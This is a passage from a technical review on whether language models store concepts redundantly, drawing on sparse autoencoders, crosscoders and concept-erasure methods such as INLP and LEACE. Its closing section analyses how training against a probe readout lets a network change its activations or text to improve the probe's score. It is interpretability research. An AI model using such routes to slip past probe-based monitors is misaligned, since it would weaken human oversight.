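Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, searched more than 600 SAEs for pairs of near-copies, meaning latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They ranked latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-copies as the average active latent.

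In standard ReLU SAEs, 26.1% of the ten most dominant latents belonged to a similar pair within that top quarter, and the top ten contained 4.7 such pairs on average. That percentage works out to an average of 2.6 latents per SAE. Three latents can form at most three pairs, so some SAEs must have much larger clusters than others.

The L1 penalty does little to prevent near-copies. If two latents with a decoder similarity of 0.7 both have an activation of 1, the sum of their directions has length √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.7) ≈ 1.84, so replacing them with one latent would lower the penalty only from 2 to 1.84. If their directions were identical, the penalty would not change. Merging them helps more in a TopK SAE, because it frees one of the *k* places. This may partly explain why Lim and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates in their TopK SAEs.

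But there is no place to save if the two latents are never active together. Zhang and Wang use the term feature sharding for latents that add nearly the same direction on separate sets of inputs. An SAE might have one latent for colour in sentences about clothing and another for colour in sentences about cars, and none for colour in general. In 21.5% of the pairs with similar decoder directions, the two latents were active at largely separate positions in the text. In another 15.3%, one latent was active mostly where the other was too, which is compatible with absorption.

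Their most detailed example is a pair of latents in a TopK SAE trained on Pythia-160M. One responds to "the", and the other to possessives such as "whose" and "'s". The two latents have a decoder similarity of 0.74 but an encoder similarity of only 0.21. In the test text, the first was active 316 times, the second 57 times, and both at once seven times.

Zhang and Wang then added each decoder direction to the model's activations at positions where neither latent was active. The two directions raised the logit of a chosen word by similar amounts, 0.56 and 0.61, and the cosine similarity between their effects was 0.94. The directions are about 42 degrees apart, but later layers evidently respond to them in nearly the same way. The simplest explanation is that the network has one direction for this kind of word and the SAE splits it between two latents, but the evidence is a single pair, selected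 as an illustration.

### What makes two latents the same feature

Whether those two latents count as one feature depends on what is compared. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish the similarity of decoder directions from co-activation,

E[f_j f_k] / √(E[f_j²] · E[f_k²]),

which is 1 when two latents are always active in the same proportion and 0 when they are never active together. They prove that one kind of similarity can be 1 while the other is 0, even if the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly:

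| Arrangement | Decoder similarity | Co-activation |
|---|---|---|
| One direction divided between latents for separate inputs | 1 | 0 |
| Two perpendicular directions, always active together | 0 | 1 |

They also define causal similarity, which compares what happens to the output when each latent is ablated. If the rest of the network is linear, it equals

co-activation × cosine similarity of the two directions' effects.

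The latents for "the" and for possessives would have a causal similarity close to zero by this formula, because they are so rarely active together. Yet their effects were almost the same when Zhang and Wang added each direction in the same places. These results are compatible because causal similarity measures what the latents do on ordinary text, while the intervention tests what their directions would do anywhere.

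A threshold on co-activation can also miss a split. If a latent in one SAE corresponds to three latents in another, each covering a third of its squared activation, its co-activation with each of them is √(1/3) ≈ 0.58. None of the three passes a threshold of 0.7, even though the original is active exactly when one of them is.

In practice the criteria often agree. When Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes, decoder similarity explained 87% of the variance in activation similarity among pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5. The choice of criterion matters much more for shards, and it also affects matching latents between layers.

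This matters most when searching for separable copies. If training could change two encodings of a concept separately, their directions would have to differ at least partly, and both would be active whenever the concept was present. Such pairs belong in the second row of the table, so a search for similar decoder directions would miss them.

An SAE might merge two real copies into one latent. Suppose that a network writes toxicity along two perpendicular directions, **w**_A and **w**_B, using different weights. On toxic text, the activation always includes **w**_A + **w**_B. The sparsity penalty is 2 with two latents and 1.41 with one latent along the sum, so it favors merging the copies, just as it favored merging "short" with "starts with S". An SAE can therefore learn several latents for one direction or one latent for two, so the number of latents for a concept is poor evidence of whether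 the network holds duplicates.

### When a split might be real

Some splits could still reflect the network's own structure. A network may well process digits and letters in base64 text differently, or use different weights to recognise threats and insults. In that case, a large SAE that separates the two describes the network better than a small one that combines them.

Stitching gives this view some support, since hundreds of latents in the larger GPT-2 dictionary carried information that the smaller one had missed. Lim and colleagues' results also support it, because groups of neighbouring latents that reappear from one SAE to the next, each active on the same tokens, are unlikely to be accidents of the starting weights. These groups suggest that crowded regions may reflect important concepts to which every SAE devotes many latents. But both findings are consistent with either a network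 that has several encodings of one concept or a network that has one encoding plus information about the context.

Clear descriptions of the split latents wouldn't show whether the network holds duplicates either. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that an SAE can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one feature into several latents. SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values also score close to fully trained ones on several of these evaluations.

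A better test would set the SAE aside and work with the network's activations. Take toxic comments in two contexts, threats and insults, and pair each with a harmless comment that is as similar as possible. Let *t* be 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for its harmless partner, and let **s**_c be whatever the network records about context *c*. The two possibilities are

- one shared encoding: **x** = **s**_c + *t***u**,
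- context-dependent encodings: **x** = **s**_c + *t***u**_c.

Subtracting the harmless activations from the toxic ones within each context cancels **s**_c and leaves the toxicity direction. If the encoding is shared, the average differences for threats and insults should point the same way, and a probe trained on threats should also work on insults. If the encodings depend on context, the directions should differ more between contexts than between two random halves of the same context.

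Different directions could still feed the same later computation, so the researcher next erases the threat direction from the activations in both contexts and checks whether the model still flags toxic comments. If the encoding is shared, the model should miss both threats and insults. If the encodings depend on context, it should miss threats but still flag insults, and erasing the insult direction should have the opposite effect. Erasing random directions of similar size would show how much of the damage comes from erasing any direction at all. Zhang and Wang ran the closest existing experiment, but they added directions instead of removing them, and their result favoured a shared encoding.

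A positive result would show that the network encodes toxicity in two ways, but not that either encoding backs up the other. If the insult encoding is inactive on threats, it can't replace the threat encoding there, so the pair fails the removal test. A penalty on a readout of the threat encoding could still leave the insult encoding unchanged. But the network would keep recognising threats despite the penalty only if training made the insult encoding respond to them too.

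## Is a feature found at many layers stored many times?

An SAE usually covers one layer, so researchers who want to follow a concept through a model train one SAE per layer, and they tend to find the concept at many layers. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) searched SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 32,000 latents, and found over 150 latents whose descriptions mention coffee. Three of them, at layers 6, 19 and 29, had the same description, "references to coffee".

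Those three latents were active on different words of the same passage about coffee, and steering with them changed the model's output in different ways. The one at layer 29 responds to the token "coff", which also begins "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" but never "coffin". Amplifying a latent at layer 18 changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Another language model wrote the descriptions from examples of text that activated each latent, so matching descriptions are weak evidence of matching features.

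The layer may also explain some of the difference in steering. Ronge and colleagues found that steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, while steering in late layers had little effect. Steering the same unchanged feature could therefore have different effects at layers 6, 19 and 29.

The 150 latents average about five per layer. Layer 18 has exactly five, and they overlapped so much that Ronge and colleagues couldn't reliably tell them apart by the coffee words that activated them. If the network kept one such group from the first layer to the last, the SAEs would return 160 latents.

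### One write, many readings

If layer 3 writes a vector **u** to the residual stream whenever the text is about coffee, and no later layer removes it, the activations at layers 3 to 32 all contain **u**. An SAE at any of those 30 layers can lower its reconstruction error by learning a latent for **u**.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which two features are present at five successive layers, and the network combines them into a new feature that is present at the last three. SAEs trained separately on each layer would return 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 latents for these three features.

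A signal can also reach a late layer in other ways. Let *c* be 1 when the text is about coffee and 0 otherwise, and suppose that layer 3 writes *c***u**. A reading of *c* at layer 20 could then have three sources:

- **Carried forward:** the vector *c***u** is still in the stream, and no layer has written it again.
- **Rewritten:** a layer in between reads *c* from **u** and writes it again, either along **u**, which strengthens the signal, or along a new direction **v**.
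- **Computed afresh:** a layer in between works out *c* from other evidence, such as the words "barista" and "espresso", without using **u**.

If layer 3 stops writing **u**, a carried or rewritten signal disappears. A fresh computation has its own weights, so it is the best candidate of the three for a separable copy.

How a signal's strength changes with depth gives a hint about its source. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that the average length of the stream's vectors grows from layer to layer. Later layers normalise the stream before they read it, so once the stream has doubled in length, a carried vector of fixed length is half as large after normalisation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) plot two latents from Pythia-160M in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*. One, for words about visual media, is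 most active in early layers and then fades, as a carried signal would. The other, for expressions of time, becomes more active with depth, so later layers are probably adding to it.

### Matching latents between layers

Two SAEs number their latents in unrelated orders, so researchers first have to match the latents at one layer to those at the next. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) does this with SAE Match, a method that uses only the SAE weights. It pairs every latent at one layer with exactly one at the other, choosing the pairing with the smallest total squared difference between the paired weights.

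They tested it on Gemma 2, using SAEs in which each latent *i* has a threshold θ_i and stays at zero until its input exceeds it. These thresholds grow with the length of the stream. Before matching, Balagansky and colleagues fold them into the weights:

**e**′_i = **e**_i / θ_i, **d**′_i = θ_i **d**_i, θ′_i = 1.

Folding leaves the SAE's output unchanged, but makes the length of each decoder vector reflect how strongly the latent contributes when active. Suppose that each layer has one latent with a threshold of 1 and one with a threshold of 3, and consider only the decoder vectors. If latents with equal thresholds have a cosine similarity of 0.7 and those with unequal thresholds 0.8, matching by direction alone pairs latents with unequal thresholds, because 0.8 + 0.8 is more than 0.7 + 0.7. After folding, matching pairs latents with equal thresholds, because that pairing scores 1 × 1 × 0.7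 + 3 × 3 × 0.7 = 7, while the other scores 1 × 3 × 0.8 + 3 × 1 × 0.8 = 4.8.

A language model then judged whether the descriptions of matched latents meant the same thing. Almost none did in the first layers, but the share with matching meanings began to rise after layer 10. Latents traced from layers 10, 12 and 20 stayed noticeably similar to their matches for about five layers.

The poor results in early layers may reflect the SAEs more than the network. The average number of latents active at once fluctuated between 59 and 141 over the first five layers, but only between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more similar averages, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations much better. One-to-one matching also pairs every latent with one in the next layer, even if its feature has disappeared or the next SAE has split it.

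Some early features keep their direction across layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares latents in a model's first two layers with random pairs of vectors. The similarity between layers was 10.7 standard deviations above chance for latents that respond to a single token, and 4.0 for latents that respond to several unrelated things. That rules out chance, but the similarity may still be moderate. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine of two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so 10.7 standard deviations would be a cosine of only 0.34.

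Balagansky and colleagues also skipped a layer and used the matched latents to predict its output, which did little harm after layer 10. But passing on the previous layer's reconstructed activations, without any matching, worked about as well in the later layers. The result mainly shows that a single late layer changes the residual stream little.

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) traced where a latent comes from by comparing its decoder direction with those of latents in the previous layer and in the current layer's attention and MLP outputs. If only the previous layer has a close match, they take the feature as carried over. Close matches in both the previous layer and the attention or MLP output suggest that the current layer processed an existing feature, and a match only in the attention or MLP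 output suggests a new one. Some latents have no close match in any of these places.

In Gemma 2 2B, latents without an active match were common up to about layer 5. From layer 16 on, a growing share had an active match only in the previous layer, and the share that came only from the MLP fell after layer 18. Late layers therefore seem to create fewer new features and pass along more existing ones.

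However, the similarity of two directions doesn't show whether an MLP rewrote a feature or computed it afresh. If an MLP reads *c* from **u** and writes it along a perpendicular **v**, this method classifies the result as new, even though the MLP only rewrote *c*. The method also classifies *c* as processed when the MLP computes it from other evidence and writes it along **u**.

### One latent for several layers

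Lindsey and colleagues avoid matching by training a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on several layers at once. Each latent has one activation, computed from all the layers together:

f_i = ReLU(Σ_ℓ **e**_iℓ · **x**_ℓ + c_i).

It has a separate decoder direction **d**_iℓ for each layer ℓ, which helps to rebuild that layer's activations:

**x̂**_ℓ = **b**_ℓ + Σ_i f_i **d**_iℓ.

Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty that weights each f_i by the total length of its decoder vectors.

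On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, so the layers share a lot of structure. Most latents had their longest decoder vector at one layer, but for many the length fell off gradually and was still substantial at most or even all other layers.

The decoder directions also drifted from layer to layer, even where their norms stayed large. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the network does not just relay these features passively. They separately compared the residual stream before an MLP layer with that layer's output. Many latents appeared in both, often with rather different directions, which suggests that MLP layers rewrite many features in new directions.

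Drift alone is weaker evidence of rewriting. Suppose a later layer leaves **u** unchanged but adds a perpendicular vector **w** of the same length whenever the text is about coffee, perhaps because the next word is likely to be a drink. The best decoder direction becomes **u** + **w**, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with **u**, so the direction drifts even though the layer didn't rewrite **u**.

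A crosscoder also can't show how many times a feature is stored. It assigns signals that are active on the same inputs to one latent, so a carried signal and a fresh computation of the same concept would share a latent. A related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, predicts each MLP layer's output using latents read at that layer or any earlier one. Palit and colleagues explain that this avoids finding a separate version of one feature at every layer, and Shi and colleagues, in their survey of superposition, cite an example in which it shortens a chain of seven steps. But the later MLP layers in the real network still compute their outputs with their own weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that an 18-layer model with such reconstructions in place of its MLP outputs gave the same most likely token as the original on only about half of prompts.

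How many layers a latent seems to span also depends on which of its weights researchers examine. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of several models. They scored each latent by adding up a quantity over the layers and dividing by its largest value, so a latent present in only one layer scores 1 and a latent equally present in all eight scores 8. In Pythia-410M, the average score was above 7 when the quantity was the length of the latent's decoder vector at each layer, but about 2 when it was the change in the latent's activation after zeroing the input from that layer.

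Demou and colleagues treat this gap as a failure of the crosscoder to find features that span layers, but a signal carried from layer to layer would also produce it. If eight layers contain the same vector, the encoder can read it from one or two of them, while the decoder has to rebuild it in all eight. A modified crosscoder, trained with random layers hidden from its encoder, roughly doubled the lower score. The language model was the same, so the score depends partly on how the crosscoder was trained.

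Lawson and colleagues used one ordinary SAE for every layer, treating each layer's activation vector as a separate example. They expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active. Over many tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on any one token they were often active at only one. The variance of a latent's activity across layers was about 100 times greater over all tokens than for a single token. Aligning the layers with a learned map made little difference, so changes in a feature's direction between layers probably don't explain this. Competition between latents might, because the SAE kept only the 32 largest activations for each vector. A latent would drop out once 32 others exceeded it, even if its feature was still in the residual stream.

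### How similar would unrelated layers look?

Similarity between whole layers is even weaker evidence of copies, because a running sum changes slowly whatever the layers add. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculate how much similarity this alone produces. They compare layers with CKA, the similarity score from 0 to 1 that Nanda and colleagues also used, and combine the scores into an effective depth. For a model with *L* layers, their formula simplifies to

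D = L² / Σ CKA(ℓ, m),

summing over all pairs of layers in both orders and including each layer with itself. If every layer were completely different from the others, D would be *L*. If all were the same, it would be 1.

Now suppose that every layer adds something equally large and entirely unrelated to what the others add. After layer ℓ, the stream contains ℓ updates, and a later layer *m* still has all of them among its *m* updates. The CKA of the two layers is then ℓ/*m*, which is 0.5 for layers 10 and 20 and 0.97 for layers 30 and 31. Putting these values into the formula gives

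D = 2L / (L + 1),

which is less than 2 for any number of layers. A 32-layer model in which no layer repeats anything would have an effective depth of only 1.94.

Gahtan and colleagues measured 16 language models, and 15 fell below this baseline, by roughly 20 to 44%. Llama-3.1-8B was 24% below it, which corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.68 over all pairs, compared with 0.52 for unrelated updates. The architecture alone could therefore produce most of the similarity. The only model above the baseline, Gemma-3-12B, fell below it once the team gave every token's vector the same length.

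The remaining similarity seems to come mostly from correlations between what different layers add. Layers that write the same features again would produce such correlations, but so would layers that add different information about related subjects. Gahtan and colleagues warn against treating a low effective depth as evidence that a model's layers are unused.

### Removing the signal and checking whether it returns

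Interventions can separate the three sources. A researcher could remove **u** from the stream just after layer 3 and let the rest of the network run, then, in a separate run, leave **u** alone and remove only what layers 4 to 20 add about coffee. For a signal read along its own direction at layer 20, the expected results are:

| Source of the signal | After removing **u** at layer 3 | After removing only the later additions |
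|---|---|---|
| Carried along **u** | Disappears | Remains |
| Rewritten along **v** | Disappears | Disappears |
| Computed afresh along **v** | Remains | Disappears |

The researcher should also check that the later layers write the signal in the intact model. If they write it only when **u** is missing, this is self-repair.

The signal has to be removed where it first appears. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether a latent is necessary by ablating it and checking whether the concept disappears from the model's responses. They suggest that if the concept remains, redundant features may be expressing it. But if the ablation is at layer 20, layers 4 to 19 have already read **u** and may have raised the probability of "espresso". The concept would then remain in the response without a second copy of the feature.

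Laptev and colleagues ran a version of this test over single layers. At layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the closest earlier match of an active latent and checked whether the latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest, so similar directions help to identify the source. Removing one match had less effect on latents with matches in both the previous layer and the current layer's MLP or attention output than on latents with only one match. Partial removal also had a less than proportional effect, which Laptev and colleagues take as a sign that other pathways still carry the information.

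Those pathways could include a fresh computation, but Laptev and colleagues edited activations at only one token at a time, so attention could have brought the same information back from other tokens, where the signal was intact. A test for a second copy would have to remove the signal from every token and track whether it returns over many layers.

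## If a concept can still be read after its direction is erased, is there a second copy?

Even within a single layer, a concept often stays readable after researchers remove the direction that a probe uses to read it. A new probe trained on what is left finds another direction, and repeating the process can find more. A network that encodes a concept only once can give the same result, so each direction is not necessarily a separate copy.

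### Erasing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe with weights **w** to predict the concept from the activations **x**.
2. Replace **x** with **x** − (**w** · **x** / **w** · **w**) **w**, so that this probe's score is zero on every input.
3. Train a new probe on the result and go back to step 2, until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

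Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from GloVe, a set of vectors that represent words. A linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly at the start, but its accuracy dropped to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", left the accuracy at 80.7%, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP. They used 300 probes to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. They concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace.

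Each probe's direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so it can't be one that INLP has already removed. A reader could easily take 300 such directions, each predicting gender, for 300 copies, or at least for a code spread across very many dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested instead that the later directions pick up subtle gender cues. But Joseph and colleagues (2026) used this kind of count to estimate how many of a video model's dimensions encode a physical variable.

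### The count depends on the coordinates

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove that the number of rounds can change even if the information in a layer stays exactly the same. In their simplest example, S and N are independent standard normal variables and the concept's label is the sign of S. A layer with two neurons has the activations

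X = (S + N, N).

Only the first neuron contains S, so the network writes S along the direction (1, 0). A probe has to cancel N to read S accurately, and the best one therefore reads X₁ − X₂ = S, along the direction (1, −1). These two directions are different, and

(1, 0) = ½(1, −1) + ½(1, 1).

Projecting out (1, −1) deletes the first half of what the network wrote and leaves the second. A new probe can then read X₁ + X₂ = S + 2N, whose correlation with S is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. The probe predicts the label correctly with probability ½ + arcsin(0.45)/π, or about 65%. INLP removes that direction too and returns a count of two.

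If the activations had been (S, N), the first probe would have read the first neuron, removing that neuron would have left only N, and the count would have been one. The two layers hold the same information, since adding N to the first neuron turns (S, N) into (S + N, N). A single edit along one direction erases the concept from either layer. For X = (S + N, N), subtracting X₁ − X₂ from the first neuron leaves (N, N).

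Jin and colleagues show that the count is two no matter how little N the first neuron contains, though the second probe reads S less accurately when there is less N. They also imitated Joseph and colleagues' procedure on artificial data in which the concept was an angle. With 4,000 examples and no mixing, all 20 runs stopped after one round. When they mixed in the other variables as in the example above, every run continued past the first round, and the average was 5.75 rounds with a cap of eight. A single edit could have erased the angle in both cases.

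INLP can also undercount encodings. Suppose two neurons each have a noisy reading of S, so that X = (S + A, S + B), where A and B are independent noise of equal strength. The best probe reads X₁ + X₂. After INLP removes that direction, only X₁ − X₂ = A − B is left, which contains no S. INLP therefore counts one direction, even though either neuron could stand in for the other. Since it can also count two directions for a single encoding, its count is not a reliable measure of how many encodings a network has. BERT may well have several encodings of gender, but 300 rounds of INLP are not evidence that it does.

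### Erasing a concept in one step

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation vector is the same for every class. This is the same as saying that no neuron's activation has any covariance with the label. The method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It first rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction and no correlations, then projects out the concept, and finally undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, the result simplifies to

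**x**′ = **x** − **d** · [**d**ᵀΣ⁻¹(**x** − **μ**)] / [**d**ᵀΣ⁻¹**d**],

where **d** is the difference between the two class averages, **μ** is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction measures how much of the concept is present, allowing for correlations between neurons, and **d** is the direction along which LEACE subtracts it. INLP uses one direction for both jobs.

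For X = (S + N, N), N averages out and **d** points along (1, 0). The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The fraction works out to a multiple of X₁ − X₂, and LEACE subtracts exactly S from the first neuron. A third method, mean projection, simply projects out **d**. The three edits compare as follows:

| Edit | Activations afterwards | Can a probe still read S? | Mean squared change |
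|---|---|---|---|
| One round of INLP | (S/2 + N, S/2 + N) | Yes, 65% accuracy | 0.5 |
| Mean projection | (0, N) | No | 2 |
| LEACE | (N, N) | No | 1 |

The choice of method matters less when the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, as in (S, N). *MidSteer* (2026) proves that if the activations also have zero mean, removing a concept's steering direction is the same as applying LEACE.

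INLP removed 360 dimensions from a layer of BERT to erase 18 part-of-speech tags and still left the tags slightly readable, while LEACE removed 17. Even 17 is not a count of copies, because with *k* classes LEACE never needs more than *k* − 1 dimensions, however many times the network encodes the concept. For the two noisy readings (S + A, S + B), LEACE subtracts along (1, 1), which erases S from both neurons at once.

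### What else a new probe can find

LEACE protects only against linear probes. After INLP was applied to GloVe embeddings, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, but a small neural network still recovered it with 85% accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that the same can happen after LEACE. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 0 on harmless comments and either 1 or −1, equally often, on toxic ones. Its average output is zero for both classes, so LEACE doesn't change it, but the square of its activation gives the label exactly. A non-linear probe would succeed here whether or not the network had a second copy of the concept.

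A concept can also remain readable because its direction was estimated inaccurately. Jin and colleagues generated activations with 1,024 dimensions, only one of which carried the concept, and projected out the difference between the class averages. They then trained a new probe and measured how often it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.88 when they had estimated the averages from 100 examples and 0.57 when they had used 8,000.

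Erasure can add information about the labels to the data. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, explains how this happens when a researcher fits the projection on the whole dataset. For example, mean projection can make the averages of toxic and harmless comments coincide. If the researcher then sets one toxic comment aside, the average of the remaining toxic comments moves slightly away from that comment, leaving it closer to the harmless average. Every comment therefore tends to end up near comments with the opposite label. By grouping examples that were as different as possible, Johansson could often recover the original labels perfectly, even when the data and labels were random. Fitting the projection on separate examples avoids the problem.

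Of what remains after erasure, other features that correlate with the concept are the most troublesome. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use such features even if the concept's own feature would give perfect accuracy. Suppose one neuron, *m*, represents anger and another, *p*, represents toxicity. The training comments that are hardest to classify have (*m*, *p*) = (1, 1) if they are toxic and (−1, −1) if they are harmless. A probe that reads only *p* classifies both correctly, at a distance of 1 from its decision boundary. A probe along (1, 1) reads both neurons and increases that distance to √2. Training that maximises this distance therefore selects the second probe over the first.

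Projecting out (1, 1) then damages both features, because it turns (*m*, *p*) into

((*m* − *p*)/2, (*p* − *m*)/2).

A mildly angry toxic comment with *m* = 0.5 and *p* = 1 now has a value of −0.25 in the anger neuron, so a later layer that checks the sign of that neuron would classify it as calm. The anger detector's output now depends on toxicity, which it didn't before. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of INLP can't undo this mixing, and that enough rounds can destroy everything in the representation.

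The test used classifiers trained not to use the concept at all. One classifier decided whether a sentence contradicted another, and INLP was used to remove information about negation words such as "nobody". If the classifier ignored negation, the removal should have made no difference. But its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation correlated with contradiction in the data used for INLP.

LEACE doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. If angry comments are more often toxic, the difference between class averages includes some anger, and LEACE removes part of that too. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several studies in which linear erasure removed useful information along with the concept. Removing only the toxicity feature would leave anger intact, but a probe could then partly predict toxicity from anger. *A Geometric Notion of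 Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case of a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The verb then determines its number, so erasing number completely would require erasing the verb. The verb is not a second copy of number, even though a probe can read number from it.

### Readable or used?

In the example with X = (S + N, N), a later neuron that reads X₁ − X₂ receives zero after one round of INLP. The neuron then gets no information about the concept, although a new probe can still predict the label 65% of the time. Measuring a probe's accuracy therefore can't replace the removal test.

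Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed erasing a property and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. As a control, they separately removed the same number of random directions, because almost any large edit does some damage. There is evidence that the model was using the property only if erasing it hurts performance more than the random removal does. As a second control, they gave the model the correct labels for the erased property and retrained its final layer, to check whether the missing property accounted for the damage.

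"Amnesic Probing" used INLP to erase information from BERT's last layer and found that the model didn't use everything a probe could read. A probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet BERT's word-prediction accuracy stayed at 94% after this information was erased. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much erasure harmed word prediction.

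The random control is only as good as the erasure method. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests. BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any erasure was 94.1%:

| Property | Method | Projections | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random removal |
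|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Basic parts of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

In the first two tests, INLP made about as many projections as the layer has dimensions (768). Random removal did even more damage, so the INLP results don't show that BERT used either property. With LEACE, erasing each property clearly hurt more than the control, but the loss for grammatical relations was 7 points rather than 85.

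Guerner and colleagues found that one direction was enough to control a property that stayed partly readable after that direction was erased. They used LEACE to find a direction for singular and plural verbs in GPT-2 and Llama 2. By their measure, which discounts correlated features, erasing it removed just over three quarters of the information about grammatical number. Changing the value along this direction made the models prefer "walk" or "walks" almost as reliably as they normally chose the correct form. Guerner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining information came from correlated features or a non-linear encoding.

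Elazar and colleagues also erased information about basic parts of speech from earlier layers of BERT and checked whether it returned. They edited every ordinary token, so attention couldn't copy the erased directions back from other words. After erasure at any of the first seven layers, new probes at later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

A concept may still be readable after erasure because the network stores a second copy, or because a later layer recomputes it from the word's identity. For example, erasing "noun" from the activations for "dog" may leave enough information to identify the word, and a later layer can then recover its part of speech. The same test with the word hidden from BERT supports the second explanation. After erasure at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 33 to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag.

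Erasing the concept from every layer prevents this kind of recovery. *LEACE* does this one layer at a time, fitting each erasure to activations that the previous erasures have changed. Erasing part-of-speech information in this way raised LLaMA-7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relies on part-of-speech information, but erasing all the linear encodings together can't show whether one encoding would have been enough.

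The removal test avoids this problem by erasing only one candidate encoding. For the two noisy readings, (S + A, S + B), this means removing S from only the first neuron and checking whether a later layer that adds the two neurons still works. A 2025 study found several directions with independent effects on whether language models refuse requests, which is better evidence of multiple encodings than any number of successful probes. But the directions may represent different concepts, such as harm and the model's uncertainty about the request.

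## What happens to a concept when training acts on a readout of it?

An erased direction stays erased only while the weights stay fixed. Training changes the weights, and if a probe's score counts in training, the network can change in ways that improve the score. Which ways are open depends on how the score enters the update. Let θ₀ be the original weights and θ the weights in training, and let r(**h**) be the score that a probe gives to activations **h**:

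| Use of the score | What the probe reads | What can improve the score |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the loss, differentiated through the probe | **h** from θ | Different activations, even for the same text |
| Reward, or a way to rank samples | **h** from θ | Different text, with changes in activations as a side effect |
| Reward from a frozen copy | **h** from θ₀ | Different text only |

Directions also move in training that never consults a probe, so the effect of a penalty means little without a baseline.

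### How far directions move anyway

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared the small language model Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained on school mathematics with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. At each of the 28 layers, Nabi took the difference between the average activations on 200 mathematics problems and on 200 factual questions. The cosine between the directions before and after training averaged 0.45 and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network. A probe fitted to the trained model still separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00 (guessing gives 0.5).

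The perfect AUC is not very impressive, because a classifier using only word counts reached 0.99. The movement wasn't specific to this direction either. At the last layer, a prompt's activations before and after training had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49, and Nabi didn't check how far unrelated directions had turned.

Estimation error can also look like rotation. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) estimates a concept's direction separately from each half of its examples, and argues that a measured rotation is meaningful only when compared with how well the two estimates agree. Nabi doesn't report this agreement. However, directions estimated in two different ways within the original model had an average cosine of 0.85, so most of the drop to 0.45 is probably real.

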